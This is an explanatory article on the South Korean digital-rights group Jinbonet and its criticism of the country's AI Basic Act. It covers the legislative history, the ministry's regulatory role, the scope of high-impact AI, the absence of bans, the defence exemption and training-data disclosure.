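# Jinbonet's opposition to provisions of South Korea's AI Basic Act

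## Who is Jinbonet, and how did it come to oppose the AI bills?

South Korea's AI Basic Act (the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence Development and Building Trust) is the country's first general law on artificial intelligence. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act provides for state support of the AI industry through research funding, training data, data centres and help for start-ups, and it puts duties on companies whose systems could do serious harm. Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet (진보네트워크센터), a South Korean digital-rights group, opposed the bills that led up to the Act and has since criticised the Act. It argued that lawmakers were writing a law for industry and neglecting the people on whom companies and public bodies use AI, though it did not object to having an AI law.

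Three of the Act's terms recur throughout the dispute. An AI business operator is a company or body that develops AI, or uses AI to offer a product or service. High-impact AI means systems that can seriously affect safety or basic rights, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of the earlier bills used "high-risk area AI" to mean much the same thing. An affected person is someone whose life, safety or rights an AI system affects, whether or not they use it themselves, such as a patient whose scan a hospital analyzes with AI. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) both promotes the AI industry and administers the Act.

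### The organisation and its allies

Jinbonet grew out of campaigns against state surveillance. Chang Yeo-kyung, who heads the Institute for Digital Rights, recounts this history in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's 2026 interview *AI Governance and Information Rights*. In 1990 Yoon Seok-yang, a soldier in the Defense Security Command, revealed floppy disks that held the military's files on civilians. The case led to the first Korean lawsuit to claim a right to privacy in personal data, and in 1998 the Supreme Court recognised citizens' rights over such data. Activists founded Jinbonet the same year to help Korean civil society use the new technology and to critically monitor how others used it.

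The group therefore became an internet provider as well as a campaigner. It supplies web hosting, email, blogs and mailing lists to civic groups and trade unions, according to the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network to which Jinbonet belongs. It also campaigns on the resident registration system, online content regulation, CCTV and location tracking. Chang says this work contributed to the recognition in 2005 of a right to control one's personal data, and to the Personal Information Protection Act of 2011. Chang is a sympathetic source, since Jinbonet helped set up the Institute for Digital Rights in 2015. Oh Byoung-il, Jinbonet's president since 2019, has worked there full time from the start, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Byoung-il Oh* profile.

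On 31 October 2024, Jinbonet and three allies sent the National Assembly *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), or "Civil-society opinion on the AI bills". The allies were the Digital Information Committee of Minbyun (Lawyers for a Democratic Society); the Institute for Digital Rights, which does research and public education; and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy (참여연대), a civic group with its own public-interest law centre.

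Jinbonet has since changed its name, and APC lists it as the Digital Justice Network (디지털정의네트워크), "formerly the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet". Two joint press notices suggest that the change came between 11 August 2025 and 7 January 2026. 참여연대's *빅데이터 및 인공지능 시대, 정보주체 권리 보호 위한「개인정보보호법개정안」발의 기자회견* (2025), about a privacy bill, uses the old name. 참여연대's *국가AI행동계획안에 대한 시민사회 의견서 공개 및 민주적 통제 장치 마련 촉구 기자설명회* (2026), about the government's AI action plan, uses the new one. Both give Oh as the head and the same telephone number, so statements under either name come from one organisation.

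Several of the cases that drew the group into AI policy were privacy cases. *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by Jinbonet and the Institute for Digital Rights, lists some of them. A chatbot called Lee Ruda produced hate speech and violated people's privacy. An immigration project at Incheon Airport gave facial-recognition data to AI developers without the consent of the people concerned. Public institutions adopted hiring software without properly assessing its risks. Travellers and job applicants in such cases are not the developer's customers and may not know that the system exists, which helps explain why affected people became so central to the group's demands.

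### How a Korean bill becomes law

Both the government and members of the National Assembly can propose bills. The Speaker refers each bill to the standing committee responsible for its subject, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute. For AI, that is the committee on science, ICT, broadcasting and communications. A subcommittee works through the text, and the committee can merge several members' bills into one. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee reviews the result before the plenary votes. The president then has 15 days to send the law back. The government fills in the details later through an enforcement decree. Bills lapse if they are still pending when the Assembly's four-year term ends.

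### The bill that lapsed

Lawmakers proposed the first AI bill in July 2020, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT's press release on the Act's passage, *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024). More bills followed, and the science committee's subcommittee passed a merged text on 14 February 2023. Chang and colleagues call the vote sudden and write that the minutes show no substantial debate on the main issues. The text included a "permit first, regulate later" clause, under which companies could launch new AI products by default and the state would restrict them only afterwards. Civil-society groups asked the full committee not to consider the bill.

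MSIT, which according to Chang and colleagues was in effect directing the bill's content, answered the groups' opinion on 26 April 2023, and the groups sent a rebuttal. On 21 August the National Human Rights Commission of Korea (NHRCK), an independent state body that issues non-binding recommendations, agreed with the groups on the main point. It advised the Speaker to remove the permit-first clause and to add safeguards against discrimination and rights violations, including human rights impact assessments.

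MSIT dropped the clause and said it had revised the bill to reflect civil society's opinions. Chang and colleagues say the ministry changed nothing else of substance and left companies' responsibilities as weak as before. They add that it privately told companies it had "minimally incorporated civil society's opposing views". By then the groups wanted the Assembly to discard the bill and start again in its next term. MSIT pushed for the bill to pass in time for the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, but the Assembly's term ended on 29 May and the bill lapsed.

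### Eleven bills and one opinion

The new Assembly started over, as the groups had wanted, but the bill it took up differed little from the lapsed one, apart from leaving out the permit-first clause. Jung Jeom-sik of the ruling People Power Party proposed it with the signatures of all the party's members, and Chang and colleagues treat it as the government's own bill.

On 1 July 2024 the groups published their first opinion for the new term, aimed chiefly at Jung's bill. They objected that it banned no AI systems and defined the high-risk areas narrowly. They also said it gave operators only light duties, with no penalties for neglecting them, and gave affected people no rights or remedies. Another objection was that developers of general-purpose AI (models with many different uses) did not have to disclose anything about their training data. The groups doubted that MSIT should be the competent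 authority, the public body that applies a law, supervises compliance and handles complaints. Because AI affects every field of policy, they urged the Assembly to form a special committee that would involve other standing committees, but the Assembly left the bills with the science committee.

Later that month Oh told the news service MLex that an alliance of 14 civic groups would write its own bill. *South Korean civic groups to draft own AI bill* (Yoo, 2024) reports that the alliance did so because it thought the government and the major parties were neglecting its calls to protect people affected by AI.

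The science committee held a public hearing on 24 September. Five weeks later, the four signatories issued the October 2024 opinion, which compared 11 pending bills provision by provision. They wrote that "most" of the bills were mainly about promoting industry, not all 11, as Yoo (2024) reported in *South Korea AI law proposals lack safety measures, civil society groups warn*. They also praised parts of several bills. They liked that Kim Woo-young's bill separated those who supply an AI system from those who operate it. They welcomed Kwon Chil-seung's clause on prohibited AI but objected that it left the list of prohibited systems to the enforcement decree. Hwang Hee's bill gave users a right to an explanation and a right to object. Lee Hoon-ki's contained an impact assessment, which the signatories wanted to make compulsory for high-risk AI.

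Much of what the groups wanted was thus already in one member's bill or another, in some form. But none of the bills provided for a supervisor independent of MSIT or penalties for operators who neglected their duties over high-risk AI. Two of the bills also revived the permit-first clause.

### A law, and soon

Oh explained the group's position in an article for APC after the Act had passed. He wrote that civil society wanted an AI law swiftly, because organisations were already using AI systems "without any regulation", but that this did not justify rushing the text. The four signatories had made the same point in October, when they asked why the Assembly should hurry to pass a bill that would do little to control high-risk AI.

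MSIT answered that AI adoption was at an early stage and that regulation should stay minimal. In response, the signatories cited incidents that had already happened. In November 2023 an industrial robot mistook a worker for a box and crushed the worker to death. The following month KB Kookmin Bank dismissed 240 call-centre staff at once after it introduced an AI service. The robot case supports their argument better, because they were asking for records that would let investigators trace the cause of an accident, and for machinery subject to safety inspection to be considered as high-risk. Nothing in their opinion would have stopped a bank from replacing staff with software.

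They also argued that a new law was needed to help people harmed by AI systems, rather than to support industry. The Framework Act on Intelligence Informatization already allowed the state to promote AI, and MSIT had drawn up a budget of about 900 billion won for AI and digital innovation in 2025. People harmed by AI had no comparable statute to rely on, although general privacy law already gave them some rights over fully automated decisions.

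### The merger and the coalition's own bill

The committee moved quickly after October. Its subcommittee adopted a unified draft on 21 November (Yoo, 2024, *South Korea key parliamentary panel adopts unified AI framework law draft*). By then, according to Chang and colleagues, the subcommittee had met only twice on the merged bill. Others besides campaigners also complained about haste. Asia Business Daily's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed* described criticism that the subcommittee had added a power for the minister to investigate companies, and omitted sanctions on prohibited AI, without enough discussion. Some lawmakers' offices told the paper that constant hearings and plenary sessions left them no time to review policy carefully.

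The full committee unanimously approved the draft on 26 November, according to the law firm Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The draft merged 19 bills, eight of which the October opinion had not examined. Five of the 19 came from the ruling party, 12 from the opposition and two from both sides jointly, according to another law firm's note, Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024). Because both sides had sponsored bills that went into the draft, the groups had no large party to turn to.

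A week later, on 3 December, the groups filed their own proposed law as a legislative petition because no Assembly member had introduced it as a bill. A petition puts a proposal before the Assembly without giving it the status of a bill. Kim Nam-geun of the opposition Democratic Party introduced the petition. According to Chang and colleagues, the law was meant to prevent the risks that AI poses to safety, human rights and democracy, and to set up procedures for redress.

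The October opinion gives more detail on what Jinbonet and its co-signatories wanted under each heading. For prevention, they asked for a list of banned systems in the statute itself. They wanted developers of high-risk AI to keep technical documents and logs and check the quality of their training data. Businesses using such systems would have to monitor them, report accidents and assess their effects on human rights. For redress, they wanted affected people to have rights, including the right to complain to an independent competent authority.

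By the time of the petition, the committee had already settled its text, more than four months after Oh announced the alliance's plan. Chang and colleagues present the petition as a stepping stone toward later amendments.

### The vote

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the day the groups filed their petition, then withdrew it, and the Assembly impeached him on 14 December. The AI bill still went ahead, among measures the parties presented as cooperation on people's livelihoods. Some lawmakers had put protections into their own bills, and Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reported disagreements in the Legislation and Judiciary Committee on 17 December over the law's scope, copyright in AI data and the new investigation power. MSIT responded that follow-up legislation could come later. Oh's claim that only civil-society organisations were critical,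 and that no lawmaker fought to protect citizens from AI's risks, is therefore too sweeping. It is close to right about the final vote on 26 December, when 260 of 264 lawmakers approved the Act, according to the IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation* (2025).

The Ministry of Science and ICT said that the law followed more than four years of gathering opinions, while Jinbonet points to the two subcommittee meetings. Both counts can be correct, because the ministry's starts in July 2020 and includes the whole life of the bill that lapsed. Chang has since said, in the Heinrich Böll Foundation interview, that the process excluded civil society. But the groups did have some input. The ministry answered their paper in writing, the science committee held a hearing, and the permit-first clause stayed out of the Act. The groups still lost on most points, and the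 Assembly spent very little of those four years debating those points.

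## Why did Jinbonet oppose the ministry, the permit-first clause and the industry bodies?

In the October 2024 opinion, Jinbonet and its three co-signatories opposed the permit-first clause, MSIT's role as the competent authority, and legal backing for an industry association and self-regulatory committees. They supported an AI Safety Institute. The Act left out the permit-first clause but kept MSIT and both kinds of industry body. It also gave the institute a legal basis.

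### The ministry as competent authority

All 11 bills assumed that MSIT would be the ministry in charge. The signatories wanted an independent body instead, though they did not say which one. They argued that MSIT had so far leaned towards promoting the industry and had shown neither expertise nor interest in protecting safety and human rights.

The Act gives MSIT tasks that can conflict. According to Shin & Kim's note on the Act, the minister works with other ministries to draw up a plan every three years to promote AI technology and industry. The same minister confirms, when a company asks, whether a system is high-impact. Operators of very large AI systems send the minister the results of their safety measures, and the minister can investigate suspected violations. If MSIT had funded a start-up that makes hiring software, and the start-up asked whether the software was high-impact, confirming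 that it was would put extra duties on a product the ministry had paid to develop.

MSIT has a practical advantage over a new regulator, which would have to hire technical staff that the ministry already has. The Personal Information Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator, was also working on its own approach to AI while the earlier bill was pending. In June 2023 its chair proposed rules that vary with the level of risk, according to Shin & Kim's *인공지능 관련 주요 법안 발의현황 및 정책 동향* (2023). But the commission's remit is personal data, and a worker injured by a robot, for example, may have no complaint about data.

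The Assembly has since added to the Act's promotion measures through amendments passed on 30 December 2025, which took effect partly in January and partly on 21 July 2026. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's list of articles shows three new ones in the chapter on technology and industry, covering help with the cost of using AI products, support for AI research institutes, and research institutions for securing AI technology. That chapter now has 17 articles, while the chapter on ethics and trustworthiness still has ten. Under the July changes, the state also confirms which AI products and services public buyers should consider first, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

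Counting articles is a crude test, because one strict duty can matter more than ten support schemes. But *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양승엽, 2025), based on the text of the Act before the amendments, similarly describes it as a mixture of the European emphasis on basic rights and the American emphasis on industry, with somewhat more weight on industry. That supports the signatories' description of the law better than their description of the ministry, because a ministry can enforce a lenient law conscientiously, and MSIT has been enforcing this one only since January 2026.

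The amendments also require policymakers to let "AI-vulnerable groups", meaning people who have difficulty using AI products and services, take part in shaping policy. The draft enforcement decree added job seekers, farmers, women returning from career breaks and employees of small firms outside the capital region to these groups, because they may lack access to expensive, high-performance AI. It did not include job seekers on the ground that employers may use AI to reject them, though Jinbonet was mainly concerned with people in that position.

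### Does a committee above the ministry help?

Ten of the 11 bills placed a committee above MSIT, five of them under the president and five under the prime minister. The signatories did not think this solved the problem, because MSIT would still do the practical work. Under the Act, the president chairs the committee, and members from outside government hold the majority. The committee can also add to the duties of companies that provide high-impact AI.

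President Lee Jae-myung's government strengthened the committee in September 2025 and renamed it the National AI Strategy Committee. According to Shin & Kim's *'AI 컨트롤타워' 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025), it gained the tasks of coordinating AI policy between ministries and checking whether they carry it out, and it grew from 45 members to 50, with the ministers of labour, health and the environment among those who joined. The wider membership partly meets one of the groups' complaints of July 2024, that a single standing committee of the Assembly was handling a subject that affects every field of policy. The labour minister, for example, can at least raise the effects of AI on workers.

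It does much less for independence, because the committee is above MSIT but has the same job of promoting AI. Shin & Kim's list of the committee's functions includes research and investment strategy, the expansion of data centres, and finding regulations to improve, but not hearing complaints from the public. At its first anniversary the committee said it would help make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers and an "irreplaceable" part of the AI supply chain, according to 박 (2026), in *국가AI전략위 2기, 기술·의제 등 글로벌 AI 핵심 공급망 박차*.

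The committee and the ministry also work closely together. In February 2026 they jointly issued *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the national AI action plan, which also serves as the three-year plan that the Act requires from MSIT. The committee was actively involved, and its divisions and task forces held about 100 meetings in three months to prepare the draft. But those meetings were about policy, and one of the plan's 12 fields is "AI regulatory innovation".

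On 6 November 2026 the committee adopted a framework for all future AI legislation. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that members of the current Assembly had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the entire previous four-year term. The committee wants ministries to amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before writing new ones. It made an exception for defence and national security, because the Act does not apply to them, and left room for a separate law on AI data centres. It aims to clarify existing standards for companies and avoid adding duties. The government is to legislate quickly if misuse of AI creates a real risk to life, physical safety or basic rights that existing law cannot deal with.

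Ha Jung-woo, the committee's full-time vice-chair, said the framework would let companies plan ahead and the public feel safe, according to 조 (2026), in *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*. The framework's principles do not include creating an independent supervisor, though the Assembly could still create one by amending the Act. At the same meeting, the committee also set up seven task forces. Two deal with safety, one on superintelligence and the other on cyber resilience, but none is specifically about redress for affected people.

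The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, argues in *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) that the committee has too much power over regulation. It would end the committee's power to dictate regulatory changes and leave the rules to the ministries responsible for each sector. That would reduce the influence of a body devoted to AI strategy, but it would still not give affected people an independent place to complain.

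The signatories' prediction has held up well on this point. The committee is now stronger than the one they wrote about and has helped ministries coordinate, but MSIT still administers the Act, and the committee above it is at least as committed to promoting AI.

### Permit first, regulate later

The permit-first clause was the opposite of the rule for medicines, under which a company must show that a medicine is safe before selling it. MSIT dropped the clause in 2023, after the civil-society groups and the NHRCK objected.

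The permit-first clause came back in 2024 in bills from both main parties, as Article 11 of a bill by Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and Article 14 of one by Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party. In October the signatories said they "actively" opposed it and pointed to its earlier removal. They gave no further reasons there, but an argument in their passage on banned AI applies equally well to the clause. They argued that companies will resist a ban if the state waits until they have built a harmful system, and that letting companies invest in products the state may later prohibit is also bad for industry.

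The merger that became the Act included both Kims' bills but not the permit-first clause. This was the groups' clearest success on institutions. Its practical effect is limited because, even without the clause, the Act does not require companies to get approval before they launch an AI product. They must still check beforehand whether a system is high-impact, and tell users in advance if a product runs on high-impact or generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). With the clause in force, companies could have cited a general presumption in their favour whenever the state wanted to add to these duties.

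Under the November 2026 framework, as under the clause, the state should act once a risk has become real. But the framework is guidance for ministries on when to propose new laws, and it leaves the Act's existing duties in place.

The two sponsors have since proposed different kinds of amendment. In August 2026, Kim Sung-won and nine colleagues proposed that the state designate and manage high-risk AI models that threaten national security or public safety, according to 안 (2026) in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. They said in the explanatory statement that powerful new models were making such threats real. Kim Woo-young's bill of July 2026 would exempt simple edits, such as colour correction, from the duty to label AI-generated content.

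The signatories also opposed a narrower concession to companies in Article 14 of Cho In-cheol's bill, a regulatory exemption for trials that would have let companies test products that existing rules would otherwise block. They doubted it was needed, because an existing law on ICT convergence already provided for such trials. No article of the Act has a heading that mentions this exemption, although Article 24 covers infrastructure for demonstrating AI.

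### Was it too early to regulate?

The dispute over the clause was part of a wider one about when to regulate AI. MSIT's argument that early adoption called for minimal regulation has some merit. Lawmakers who write detailed rules before they know how people will use a technology may target the wrong risks, and small companies find the cost of compliance hardest to bear. Companies added that Korea should not miss a "golden opportunity" to develop AI. Oh Byoung-il replied in an article for APC that the country might miss its golden opportunity to set up governance for safe and trustworthy AI.

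The signatories disputed the ministry's premise. They said neither the robot death nor the dismissals at KB Kookmin Bank were isolated cases. Robot accidents were increasing in Korea and abroad, and job cuts were spreading through call centres, especially in finance. Self-driving cars were already on the road. Public bodies had rushed to adopt generative AI after the president told officials to use ChatGPT, and welfare services, the police and prosecutors were adopting AI too.

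These examples show that AI was already in use where mistakes can lead to job loss or death. They do not show how often it caused harm, and the signatories gave no figures. The signatories also said they were not asking for unnecessary regulation. They wanted the law to reduce risks, make someone responsible and compensate for harm, and none of these requires a full forecast of how the technology will develop. For instance, keeping records so that investigators can explain an accident is useful at any stage.

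The early-stage argument is now hard to maintain, whatever its merits in 2024. 박 (2026) reports in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설* that the government justifies its November 2026 framework on the grounds that AI has spread and demand for AI legislation is rising fast in every field, including medicine, manufacturing and education. The government still prefers clearer standards to new duties in the framework, because it wants laws to be consistent with each other and predictable for companies. To answer that reasoning, Jinbonet would need different arguments from those it used in 2024.

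### The industry association and the ethics committees

Three of the 11 bills provided for an AI promotion association, and eight provided for private self-regulatory committees. The signatories accepted that companies were free to form such bodies, but questioned why a law should name them and create a basis for supporting them. They thought both were likely to become lobby groups for business. They wanted any available state money to be spent on teaching people about AI and their rights, because AI could harm almost anyone.

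The Act provides for a Korean AI promotion association in Article 26, in the chapter on industry, and for private-sector AI ethics committees in Article 28, in the chapter on ethics. CSET's translation of the Act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), says in its introduction that the law encourages such committees.

The fear of lobbying applies much more to the association than to the committees. An association brings companies together around a common interest, and a place in the statute gives it a standing with MSIT that civic groups do not have. The committees let organisations check their own work against the state's ethics principles, so the worry there is that a company's own committee may be reluctant to find fault with the company. There was also little time to see how well the committees worked under the new rules, because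 the government did not issue its AI Ethics Principles, *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), until 21 August 2026, seven months after the Act took effect.

### The AI Safety Institute

The signatories agreed with the government about the AI Safety Institute. Britain, the United States and Japan had already set up institutes to test advanced AI, and South Korea made its own plan official at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to 유, 노 and colleagues at the Software Policy & Research Institute. Only two of the 11 bills, those by Ahn Cheol-soo and Jung Jeom-sik, provided for such an institute.

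The institute opened in November 2024, a month before the Act passed, as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded research body within MSIT's remit. Article 12 gave its work a statutory basis. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* explains that the Act makes the Minister of Science and ICT responsible for setting up, designating or operating the institute, which studies safety risks and cooperates with others on them.

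The institute is therefore not independent of the ministry. The signatories still had good reason to support it, because it could supply some of the safety expertise they said MSIT lacked. But it is a research body, not the independent authority they asked for. If its researchers find a dangerous fault in a company's system, the minister, not the institute, has the power to order the company to correct it.

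## Which AI systems did Jinbonet say the Act fails to cover?

Jinbonet argued that the Act covers too few AI systems. It said that the list of high-impact areas is too narrow and that the Act bans no AI practices. It also objected that the Act exempts AI for defence and national security, and that it does not require developers of general-purpose AI to disclose anything about their training data. Companies complained instead that the Act's definitions could cover almost anything.

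### How the Act defines high-impact AI

The definition in Article 2 combines a general test with a list. In CSET's translation, a system is high-impact if it could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in one of these areas:

- energy supply
- production of drinking water
- health care services
- medical devices, including digital ones
- nuclear materials and facilities
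- analysis of biometric information, such as faces and fingerprints, for criminal investigations or arrests
- judgments or evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as those on employment and loans
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checking who qualifies for a public service
- student assessment in early childhood, elementary and secondary education

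The government can add further areas through the enforcement decree.

A system has to meet both conditions. Software that looks for tumours in hospital scans meets them. Software that orders the hospital's stationery does not, because a mistake would harm nobody. A companion chatbot that encourages self-harm could threaten a user's life, but it also falls short because companionship is not a listed area.

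Most of the bills used the term "high-risk area AI". The October 2024 opinion recommended "high-risk AI", the term in Kwon Chil-seung's and Hwang Hee's bills, because not every system in a risky area is itself risky. The Act uses a different term, but its general test makes the same distinction. This recommendation made the law narrower, whereas most of the signatories' other requests would have widened it.

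MSIT's 2025 guideline has companies apply the two conditions in turn, according to the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI BASIC ACT GUIDELINE COMMENTARY SERIES (3)* (2025). A company first checks whether its system belongs to a listed area. It then considers the system's purpose, functions and context, which rights are at stake and how much the system increases the risk to them. It should also consider positive effects and social acceptability. A company could therefore argue that a useful and popular tool is not high-impact, even if its mistakes would badly hurt a few people.

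The signatories also objected to most bills' definition of AI as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities. They pointed out that older software did some of this too, including translation programs that predate today's neural networks. They asked for a definition compatible with the one used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The EU and the United States had also adopted the OECD's definition. The Act keeps the old wording for "artificial intelligence" but adds an OECD-based definition of "AI system", and only AI systems can be high-impact. Chang and colleagues welcomed this in their February 2025 report.

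### The missing areas

The signatories wanted the statute to name high-risk uses as specifically as possible because companies would bear heavy duties for them, so they objected that Kwon's bill left the whole list to the enforcement decree. They drew their additions from other members' bills, the EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The additions compare with the Act as follows.

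| Use of AI that the signatories wanted on the list | Does Article 2 name it? | Did the February 2025 report still call it unclear? |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric analysis outside criminal investigation and arrest | No | Yes |
| Emotion recognition | No | Yes |
| Rulings and decisions by courts and the executive | Only some decisions by public bodies | Yes |
| Investigation and prosecution | Only biometric analysis | Yes |
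| Elections and voting | No | Yes |
| Operation of communications networks | No | Yes |
| Machinery and products subject to safety rules, including children's products | Only medical devices and transport | Yes |
| Immigration, asylum and border control | Not by name | Not mentioned |
| Education and vocational training | Only student assessment up to secondary school | Not mentioned |
| Water, gas, heating and electricity | Energy supply and drinking water | Not mentioned |
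| Military and intelligence work | No, and the Act exempts much of it | Treated as a separate objection |

Chang and colleagues were right to say it is unclear whether the Act covers these uses, rather than say it excludes them all. The entry on employment and loans covers judgments "such as" those two, so it might also include pricing a person's insurance, and perhaps even a court ruling. No entry has similar wording that could cover elections or communications networks, so the complaint is stronger for those uses.

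The report credited the Assembly with adding student assessment, which Jung Jeom-sik's bill had left out. This met only part of the October request, which also included vocational training, the allocation of educational opportunities and resources, and the detection of cheating. If a university uses AI to accuse a student of cheating, the new entry does not apply, because it covers education only through secondary school.

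### Three systems under the definition

The Act covers a hiring tool that scores applicants, because employment is one of its examples and a low score can keep someone from getting a job. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), a note on the Act and decree in force, also gives hiring as an example of a high-impact area. A tool that only arranges interview times probably does not meet the general test.

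The Act puts the duties on AI business operators. Shin & Kim explain that users, meaning those who receive an AI product or service, have none. An employer that buys a tool to screen its own applicants may count as a user, so it might have no duties under the Act even though the tool's developer would.

The signatories had already raised this problem in October, when they asked whether a hospital that uses AI to diagnose patients was an operator or a user, and whether a person whom a public body assesses for welfare was a user at all. The Act partly answers them by defining affected persons separately, which Chang and colleagues welcomed, but it does not settle whether the hospital is an operator or a user.

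The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a US trade body for technology companies, similarly complained that the Act and the draft decree apply the term "AI business operator" too broadly and inconsistently (CCIA, 2025). It wanted the decree to separate the duties of developers from those of companies that build AI into a service, and to reserve "user" for the person who finally receives the service. Both the trade body and the civic groups needed this distinction, the former to give its members legal certainty and the latter to make someone answerable to the patient.

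It is uncertain whether the Act covers emotion-recognition tools at work, because the list does not mention them. If an employer uses one to judge job applicants or decide whom to dismiss, the entry on judgments about a person's rights and obligations probably covers it. If managers use the tool only to see which call-centre workers sound irritated, there may be no judgment for that entry to cover, though the workers are still constantly observed.

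The Act only partly covers police CCTV that predicts behaviour. In his article for APC, Oh Byoung-il wrote that the police had reportedly finished developing and testing cameras intended to identify and track people and to predict crime and behaviour. He asked what would stop the police from using them to watch citizens. When officers use such a camera to find a suspect's face during an investigation, they are analysing biometric information for a purpose the Act lists. But a camera that flags a stranger's movements as suspicious may not identify anyone, and there may be no crime to investigate yet. The signatories had proposed adding an entry for crime prevention, which would have covered that use.

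### No banned practices

Of the 11 bills, only Kwon's had a clause on prohibited AI. It left the decree to specify the banned systems and set out broad exceptions in the statute. The signatories wanted the law itself to list the bans, with narrow exceptions for each. They pointed to the EU, which bans several practices and can fine violators up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Their examples included social scoring, real-time remote biometric identification, predictive policing, and databases of faces scraped from the internet, such as the one built by the US company Clearview AI.

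According to Chang and colleagues, the government replied that only the EU had banned particular AI systems and that bans could hold back industry. Lee Hae-min, a Rebuilding Korea Party lawmaker and former Google employee, defended the omission in Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*. Lee said "You cannot regulate imagination" and argued that a framework law should be flexible so that the Assembly could later write specific laws for each field. Lee also compared regulation to traffic rules, which Lee said had helped the car industry grow.

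Lee's point about imagination is a good reason not to ban systems that nobody has built, but it is a weak answer to the signatories, because companies or governments had already built or tried the systems they named. The comparison with traffic does not rule out bans either, since traffic law forbids some conduct outright, such as drunk driving. But a system can be unlawful without appearing on a list of banned AI. *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, notes that existing rules on privacy, copyright and illegal content still apply. A company that scraped images of Korean faces could therefore face a privacy case, but privacy law is less certain to stop it than a ban written for the purpose.

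Jinbonet's foreign comparisons have also weakened since 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order as part of a turn towards deregulation, as 전수봉 (2025) describes in *AI 기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향*, a report for the think tank CFE. The EU has since delayed its rules for high-risk AI, but its bans have applied since February 2025, and the delay does not change which uses it considers dangerous. The signatories can still cite Europe on what a law should cover, but they can no longer argue that the United States is moving the same way.

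### The exemption for defence and national security

Article 4 exempts AI from the Act if it is developed and used exclusively for defence or national security and the decree designates it, according to Chambers' *A New Era for AI*. Oh called this exemption a "toxic clause". The signatories had asked for nearly the opposite in October, when they listed espionage, counter-intelligence and the operation of weapons among possible high-risk uses.

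Lawmakers exempted defense and national security AI from the Act at the request of the National Intelligence Service, Chang and colleagues write. They distrusted the agency because of its history of human rights violations and political interference, and the army because it had just taken part in President Yoon's martial law. The government and the National Assembly said a separate law should cover these systems. Chang and colleagues answered that nobody knew when that law would come, and suggested applying the Act in the meantime and passing a special law later if necessary.

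A separate law is reasonable in principle, because an army cannot publish how its targeting software works. The EU's AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the groups can find little support in it. Their argument about timing is stronger, because the exemption took effect with the rest of the Act in January 2026, and in November the National AI Strategy Committee was still treating the field as a matter for separate legislation.

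### General-purpose AI and its training data

Most of the bills regulated generative AI, mainly by requiring companies to label its output. The signatories thought this was too limited, because the model behind a chatbot can also make predictions or help decide who gets a loan, and a rule about generated text or images does not cover those uses. They wanted the law to regulate general-purpose AI, requiring labels when it generates content and imposing safety duties on the developers of the riskiest models.

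The signatories also wanted developers to publish an outline of their training data and explain how they had dealt with copyright and personal information. They argued that otherwise, people whose work or data a company had used would not know enough to challenge it. Kim Woo-young's bill came closest, because it defined general-purpose foundation models and made developers of high-risk ones report information about their training data. But it did not require them to publish that information, so a novelist or photographer would still not have been able to read it.

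The Act requires labels for generative AI and safety measures for very large systems, but Chang and colleagues found no general duty to disclose training data. Companies that provide high-impact AI must be able to explain the data behind it, according to Bae, Kim & Lee, though this duty does not cover general-purpose models as such. MSIT had left copyright in AI data for possible later legislation. The amendments that took effect in 2026 added a definition of "training data", but DLA Piper mentions it as part of the Act's support for industry and lists no duty to disclose the data.

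The safety duties also apply to few models. The decree limits them to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. According to Shin & Kim, a system must also use the most advanced technology and be likely to have a broad and serious effect on fundamental rights. Biden's order used the same computation threshold for its reporting rules. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as much.

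### The complaint that the definition is too broad

전수봉 found that companies welcomed the Act because it reduced policy uncertainty, but feared that its vague definition of high-impact AI would apply very widely. CCIA called on MSIT to resolve serious concerns about the scope of high-impact AI before finishing the decree. ITIF objected to the definition of the more basic term "AI system", which it wanted to limit to systems that create new governance problems so that the Act would not cover ordinary software. The signatories had also worried about ordinary software, but ITIF considers the OECD wording that satisfied them too broad.

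Choi Kyoungjin, a law professor at Gachon University, told Financial News (2026) that unclear regulation is worse than strict regulation. Choi's main example was the definition of high-impact AI, which covers systems that may have a significant impact "or pose a risk". A very safe device that detects heart attacks early could qualify because it has a large effect on human life, but it is not obvious that it belongs in the same category as a dangerous one. The Korean Association of Artificial Intelligence Law has sent the Assembly proposals to amend the Act.

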